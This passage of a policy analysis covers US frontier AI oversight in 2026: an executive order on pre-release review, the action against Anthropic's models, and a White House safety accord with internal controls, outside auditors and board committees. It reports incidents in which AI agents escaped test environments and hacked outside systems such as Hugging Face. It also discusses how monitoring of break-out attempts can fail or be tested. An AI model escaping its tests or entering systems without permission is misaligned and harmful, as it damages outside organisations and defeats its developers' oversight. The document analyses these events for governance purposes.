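Executive Order 14409 asks the two sides to choose partners together, which could mean anything from officials giving advice to officials holding a veto. CNBC's account relies on two unnamed sources, so it doesn't settle how much power officials have. A veto over partners would be valuable even if officials never blocked a public release, because a company that gets a model early can repair its systems before its competitors do.

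### How voluntary the programme was

| Step | What the government did | Could the company refuse? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May agreements | Asked for access to new models | Yes, with no stated penalty | Five developers had agreements |
| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Required a licence for use by foreigners | No | Anthropic disabled both models for everyone |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited release | In law, yes | OpenAI waited 13 days to release it publicly |
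| Customer lists | Reportedly required approval | The White House says yes; CNBC's sources disagree | The companies' control over their own lists is in doubt |

The official's claim that companies need no permission is accurate about Executive Order 14409 but not about June as a whole. When Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic, he wrote that "a license is no longer required" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), which means one had been required before. He also said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

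It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's cooperation on GPT-5.6 was voluntary. OpenAI said it was, and the company had been working with officials on the release since before the order against Anthropic. But it launched the preview two weeks after that order, when it had already seen what could happen to a competitor. A company in that position might agree to a request it would otherwise have refused, and outsiders could not tell whether it had done so.

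Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton business school, called the result a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, described an informal licensing system with no consistent rules. The comparison is fair in that the government did control who could use the models. But an ordinary licensing system publishes its criteria and usually allows appeals, and Anthropic had neither protection in June.

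### Whether Sacks was right

Events supported Sacks's prediction that the government would end up controlling releases. They gave less support to his remedy, because the control over Anthropic came through export law, which Trump could have used whether or not he signed the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that a government with no settled process would improvise under pressure. That fits what happened in June rather well, although by then the order existed, with its framework unfinished.

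After the GPT-5.6 request, Sacks wrote that the United States would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, he called the model's performance concerning and said that this was how to lose the AI race. Investors worried that companies would be worth less if officials could delay their most valuable products.

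How much a review sets back American companies depends on how far ahead they are. Britain's AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead if the company did nothing else in the meantime, but might use up almost none if it ran alongside the company's own tests.

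The same lead can also be an argument for a review, because giving trusted partners early access lets defenders use the model during those months, before criminals can download a comparable one. Kimi K3 was still worse at hacking than the leading American closed models, so the reviews had not yet eliminated the United States' lead in that area.

Many of the companies' complaints were about unpredictability. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that building is hard "when there's a moving target". A fixed 30-day review that starts on a known date would be easier to plan for than a request that could arrive in the week of a launch.

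### The unpublished framework

Officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary process. On 4 August, they presented it at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies at the meeting agreed to it. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), the administration told them it would not publish the text.

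Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended or were briefed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Several agencies would share the review. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch. During the review, companies would keep the models in high-security environments that log every use and limit access even for their own staff.

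Testing a nearly finished model avoids a problem the British and American institutes had in 2024, when they received an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools. But a finished model is ready to sell, so each day of review is more likely to delay the launch. The limits on staff would also make it harder for a company to use a dangerous model internally before anyone outside had tested it. That concern was recent in August, as OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face.

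There is good reason to keep the contents of the tests secret. If the NSA published its benchmark, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn which abilities worry the government most. But publishing the time limits, the definitions and the rules for choosing trusted partners would not help anyone cheat. The White House did not answer Semafor's question about why it kept the framework private.

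The secrecy is hardest on smaller developers. A company that officials did not brief may stay out because it doesn't know what it would be agreeing to, and customers may then prefer rivals whose models look government-approved. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, objected on behalf of the public: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

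Adam Thierer, who defends permissionless innovation, reached a similar conclusion from the opposite side, predicting something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. His prediction seems exaggerated if it describes only the framework, since Biden's reporting rule was compulsory. It is more persuasive if it also covers the order against Anthropic, because Biden's rule never took a model off the market.

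### Leaving out open-weight models

The framework apparently doesn't cover open-weight models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) suggests the likely aim was to help the United States compete, since the main Chinese rivals release open-weight models. American companies that do the same can launch without waiting.

Exempting open-weight models is backwards from a security standpoint. Anthropic could repair Fable 5's safeguards after release, but nobody can do that for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The exemption is reasonable only while American open-weight models are clearly less capable than the closed ones, and the government could have achieved the same result by applying one threshold to both.

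No American framework could have required Chinese companies to submit their models before release. The US center can still download and test those models afterward, as it did with DeepSeek's. The exemption may have drawbacks as well as benefits for open-weight developers in the United States. Some were unsure whether they could volunteer a model and feared that customers would treat the lack of a review as a warning.

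Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, argued that a voluntary process for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies. He wanted a predictable process set out in law. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, also wanted a law and argued that the work belonged in a civilian agency, where the public could see and question it.

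### One agency sets and applies the standard

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark measures the wrong thing, nobody outside the NSA has the authority to catch the error. Suppose the benchmark tests the ability to break into old software, and a model is poor at that but excellent at tricking employees into giving up their passwords. The NSA would conclude that the model falls below the threshold, and checking the decision against the same benchmark would not reveal the mistake.

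The order partly addresses this objection, because three departments design the benchmark and the NSA director must consult other officials before deciding. These are useful checks against careless mistakes, but all of the officials work for the same president, and none of them can overrule the director.

The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already work for national security agencies, have secure buildings and don't rely on money from AI developers. Government officials would still make the final decision. The Federation accepts that the extra step would take time and money. The step could also be hard to fit into 30 days. One solution would be for the centres to check the benchmark once, before anyone uses it, and then review a sample of decisions.

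The second, simpler proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, such as running a power grid. A bank that did not get early access could then see whether it had failed to qualify or officials had passed it over for another reason.

### First access before Britain

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

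By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations without giving it to the British institute. In the spring, by contrast, both governments had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release.

The American reason has some merit, since sharing a model that can break into hardened networks with another country is a sensitive matter. But the British institute already had experience with such models. Britain would have lost a few weeks if the request had only changed the order of testing, but if the American review had taken all the time before a launch, the institute could not have tested the model before release.

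The White House reversed the request within about three weeks, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. Neither the companies nor the administration had responded to the story when the Straits Times carried a Reuters account of it, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Consistent with the report, the British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, in the days before its public release.

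### The condition of the US center

The US center took on much of this work while losing its leaders. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns as director in April and removed him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites an official who said the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing his entry paperwork. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic.

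His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after three months. Arvind Raman took over as acting head while remaining director of NIST. The center still had no permanent leader in November.

The center was also short of money. It had started with only $10 million, and Executive Order 14409 gave agencies more work to fund from their existing budgets. A small team can test one or two models a month if other agencies lend it experts, but it will struggle to repeat tests on final versions or study new methods.

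By November the center had also stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The center is part of the Commerce Department. Direct contact with the White House may speed up decisions involving several agencies, but it also makes it harder for testers to report unwelcome results.

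June provides an example of why that matters. Anthropic says that the center's researchers tested Fable 5's original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That finding would be awkward for the department that had issued the order, but it doesn't show that the researchers disagreed with the order, since strong safeguards can still have a gap. The center has published no report on those tests, so the public has only Anthropic's word for the results.

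## The White House accord and outside audits, September to December 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page statement on how the companies would supervise their own frontier models. Its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but the administration calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people, but the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. The accord therefore covers the frontier models that companies already sell.

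Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had joined the White House pledges of 2023 and develop their own models. Only five of the sixteen companies that made those pledges signed the accord, and the sixth signatory, xAI, had not made them.

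### Why the companies signed

Over the summer, AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered outside systems without permission, and Meta also disclosed a testing incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These cases explain the accord's most specific promise, that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Companies made no similar promise in 2023.

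The midterm elections were also five weeks away. In a September poll, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

Fear of federal regulation explains less of the companies' willingness to make commitments than it did in 2023. Trump said on the day of the signing that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology, and Congress was at an impasse. Lawsuits are a more plausible motive. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company in court can cite an outside audit as evidence that it took care,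 as chemical companies could cite their membership of Responsible Care.

### The four promises

The accord consists mainly of four "layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out almost in full:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, meaning whether they pursue the aims their developers intended. It does this during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
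2. **An internal team.** Staff make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve.

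These promises address governance, where Stelling and colleagues found safety frameworks furthest behind known good practice. The accord also reverses xAI's earlier decision to drop a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. But Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already doing some of what they promised or had already committed to it. For instance, OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024.

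Several layers of checking are better than one if they catch different mistakes. Suppose the company behind Heron, the imaginary hacking model, has software that misses one in ten of Heron's attempts to break out of a test, and the internal team and the auditor would each catch half of the attempts that reached them. If the three layers' errors are independent, only 2.5 percent of attempts escape them all. But if the company forgot to monitor one of its test networks, and the team and the auditor examine only the monitoring that exists, every attempt on that network goes unnoticed, however many layers there are.

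### What "morally binding" means

Trump described the accord as "morally binding". The companies made their commitments publicly, so a company that breaks them can expect criticism and embarrassment. The text contains no penalty, and Duball found that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. In that respect the accord resembles the 2023 pledges.

Trump told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misused frontier models. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls, the FTC might have a case, and so might investors who relied on the claim. A company that admitted it had hired no auditor would break the accord but give the FTC and investors little basis to sue.

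The government could still pressure a company informally. The June order against Anthropic's models showed that officials could use other laws to block access to a product at short notice. Companies would presumably remember this when deciding whether to ignore the accord, and it might make them more likely to comply. But informal pressure is a poor substitute for a known penalty, because neither the companies nor the public can tell in advance what would trigger it.

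Even the people closest to the accord described it differently. Amodei stressed that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's break-ins. The accord's text supports Jia's view more strongly, since any regulation in it depends on the companies themselves.

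### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

At the signing, Trump said he might create a ten-person board to police AI safety. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The vice chairs include Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump had appointed in 2025 to run Pentagon research, the federal personnel office and the FTC, respectively. Ferguson's presence may make the FTC more relevant than Trump's remarks suggested.

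The Force has a broader job than supervising the accord. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes Trump's announcement that he wants it to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI. It will also coordinate among consumers, AI companies, the government and religious groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*. So the same officials are responsible both for the industry's success and for asking whether it has kept its promises. The US center has a similar conflict. The industry is also politically close to the president. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a committee that supports Trump.

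The accord had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December after a meeting between the Force and the companies. The table is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
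| 31 December 2026 | Publish a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether it is complying |

The accord's dates make its promises much easier to check. By New Year, for example, anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. But the roadmap is the only item that has to be public, and the board meeting is only an aim. No auditor has a deadline for finishing an audit, and the companies have no common deadline for putting the full set of controls into operation, fixing the problems auditors find, or agreeing on the shared standards their regular meetings are supposed to produce.

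The deadlines are also in an awkward order. A company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due and before its board committee is expected to meet. Management could therefore choose the auditor without the independent directors, and the auditor could start work before the standards are finished. The auditor might help write them, but would then be judging its own advice, as SaferAI did when it scored G42's framework.

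### What the auditor would check

Brundage and colleagues give frontier AI auditors the job of verifying a company's safety and security claims and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards. The accord gives auditors the narrower task of checking whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the wording.

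Suppose Heron's company designs a filter to block 90 percent of requests for attacks, and it blocks 91 percent. A rival aims for 99 percent and blocks 98. Auditors would find that Heron's filter is operating as intended and the rival's isn't, so a customer who saw only their verdicts would choose the product that lets through more than four times as many of these requests. Auditors need a standard that applies to both companies, or at least the freedom to say that a company's target is too low.

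The minimum standards due in January are internal, so each company could write different ones. The companies could agree on a common standard at their regular meetings, or borrow from the European code of practice, which most of them have signed at least in part. The US center is the obvious government body to write a common standard, since voluntary standards are part of its job, but it is short of money and permanent leadership.

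Auditors certified the management systems of Responsible Care's members, but this made no discernible difference to emissions or accidents. If AI auditors likewise confirm only that a company has a team, a policy and a committee, the accord will deserve to be called both bureaucratic and ineffective. The burden of the audits is not a strong objection, because the six companies are among the richest in the world and have already promised to bear it.

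The accord's scope is fairly strong in one respect, because it covers training as well as deployment. The 2023 testing pledge dealt with releases, and the European AI Act may exempt internal tests. The summer's break-ins happened during tests, so an audit confined to released products could have missed them. It is less clear whether "deployment" includes a model used only by the company's own staff.

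### Access and assessors inside the company

An auditor can read a company's documents, interview its staff or test its systems, and the evidence gets much better with each step. To check the monitoring software at Heron's company, for example, an auditor could stage break-outs without telling the people who run the software, which would provide evidence that reading the company's monitoring policy could not. If the software catches all 50 staged attempts, the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 6 percent of attempts like those, because 0.94⁵⁰ is roughly 0.05. Showing a miss rate below 1 percent with the same confidence would take about 300 attempts without a miss.

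Such tests require access to live internal systems, permission to run a simulated attack, and enough time to design attempts like those a real model would make. The accord grants none of these explicitly. A company could hire a respected auditor, give it only a folder of policies and two days of interviews, and still claim to have kept its promise. That audit would resemble the lowest of the four levels described by Brundage and colleagues, who recommended the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

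A single visit also goes out of date quickly, as Anthropic's own review of Claude Mythos Preview did. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, considers placing outside assessors within the company instead. An embedded assessor could watch how staff respond to an alarm, follow a model from training to release, and notice when a safeguard that existed in March is gone by June. Companies might prefer this to sending data to outsiders, because the sensitive material would not have to leave the building.

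The idea has a precedent in American banking, where regulators already keep examiners at the largest banks. The main danger is that assessors can lose some of their detachment when they work alongside the staff they inspect and may hope to join them one day. In 2014, for example, secret recordings by a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York appeared to show colleagues reluctant to challenge Goldman Sachs. Rotating assessors every year or two would help, although each new one would need time to learn the company's systems.

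The accord neither requires embedded assessors nor rules them out. A company that wanted a credible audit could start with them in January.

### Who chooses and pays

A company that pays its auditor can also replace it, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

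The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show that payment alone was responsible. An AI audit also requires far more judgement than taking a reading from a chimney. Still, the experiment is much better evidence than most of what either side has in the debate over AI audits, and it suggests that rules on independence can change what auditors report.

The accord calls for an "independent" auditor without defining the word. A reasonable definition would at least bar the auditor from selling the company other services. Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for Enron in 2000 than from auditing its accounts, and Congress banned many such arrangements after Enron collapsed. It would also help if the board committee hired the auditor for a fixed term at a fixed fee, and if the company had to explain any dismissal publicly.

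The board committee is only as independent as the board. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace its directors. A stronger arrangement would copy the Gujarat audit experiment, with all six companies paying into a fund and someone outside them assigning the auditors. The Force could organise this without a new law if the companies agreed.

Frontier AI also has few qualified auditors. Many people who understand these models well used to work for one of the developers or rely on them for access to models. With six companies hiring auditors in the same month, some auditors will probably have conflicts of interest, and it would be better for companies to disclose those conflicts than to claim there are none.

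### Where the findings go

Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, which makes sure that the company deals with any problems. This is sensible for ordinary findings, and better than reporting them to the managers responsible. It may also help when warnings come from inside the company. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those warnings would have been harder to ignore if an internal team and an auditor had reported directly to independent directors.

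The auditor can report no further than the board, however. Suppose Heron's auditor finds that the monitoring doesn't work, and the committee decides to release Heron anyway because a rival is launching the same week. The auditor can protest or resign, but it has nobody outside the company to report to, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid it from telling anyone. California protects employees who report serious dangers, but an outside auditor isn't an employee. In financial auditing, by contrast, if a board fails to address a serious illegal act that its auditor has reported, American law requires the company to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the auditor must do so if the company doesn't.

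The companies also did not promise a public report, although they said the four layers would give customers and the public confidence. Full publication would be unwise, since an audit might describe exactly how to get past a model's protections. The nuclear industry's inspectors kept their reports secret too, but a regulator also inspected the same reactors. AI companies could publish the auditor's name and conflicts of interest, the systems it examined, the access it had, the standard it applied, and how many serious problems remained open, without helping any attacker. Without these details, outsiders would know little more than that an audit had taken place.

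### The accord beside the pledges of 2023

| Subject | White House pledges, 2023 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Staff and outsiders attack major new models to look for a list of dangers, including bias and self-copying | Controls monitor abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry |
| Sharing information | Companies join a forum on safety standards | Companies meet regularly to update standards |
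| Model weights | Companies limit access and watch for insider threats | No promise |
| Flaws that outsiders find | Companies offer bounties or prizes | No promise |
| AI-made content | Companies mark audio and images | No promise |
| Public reporting | Companies report on each significant new model | No promise |
| Risks to society | Companies do research | No promise |
| Society's greatest challenges | Companies support useful projects | No promise |
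| Checking the promises | None | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |

The accord covers fewer subjects than the old promises but checks them far more extensively. Dropping subjects such as society's greatest challenges is reasonable, because the old promises on them were too vague to check. Dropping the protection of model weights is worse. Companies scored just 17 percent on that promise in the study by Wang and colleagues, and a thief who steals a model also escapes every control its developer has built. An auditor might treat theft as part of cybersecurity, but the accord's wording is about what models do, so a company could reasonably disagree.

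Public reporting is the other serious omission. If Wang and colleagues repeated their study for the accord, again using only published material, they might find that a company had announced a team, an auditor and a committee, but be unable to tell whether any of them was doing much.

Five of the accord's signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, also made the older commitments, which nobody has withdrawn. Those commitments were to last until regulation replaced them. Because the accord is voluntary, it doesn't replace them, and the five companies should still be publishing reports and protecting their model weights.

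### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations", so they would find it awkward to argue that a legal duty to hire an auditor was unworkable. If Trump vetoed such a duty, he would be rejecting promises he had signed himself. A bill that copied the accord is therefore probably the easiest AI safety law to pass, but it would have the same weaknesses. If companies only had to show that their controls operated as intended, a legal duty would give them a reason to design less demanding controls. Lawmakers would do more good by adding a common standard, a right of access, a public summary and a duty to report serious unresolved findings to a government agency.

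Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a tougher proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to go through a Department of Energy testing programme before release, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. Congress has not passed the bill, which lapses when the next Congress begins, so the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

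Any such law needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, which would require many Republican votes. The same applies to any law that creates fines, gives the US center a legal right to test models, or increases its budget. Democrats could attach a measure to a spending or defence bill that Trump wants, which would make a veto less attractive, but he could still veto it.

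On its own, Congress can decline to pass a federal law that overrides California's and New York's, which would leave those states' duties in place unless a court struck them down. The Senate can question Trump's nominees about the accord before it votes on them. Committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and the law firm WilmerHale expects both (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). In February, a committee could ask each signatory who its auditor is, what the auditor was allowed to see and whether the board committee has met. It could also demand the audit reports once they exist. Companies might resist. Criminal charges for defying a subpoena depend on the Justice Department, which answers to Trump, and a civil lawsuit to enforce one can take years. But a chief executive who had signed a public promise to hire an auditor would find it hard to refuse to name one under oath.
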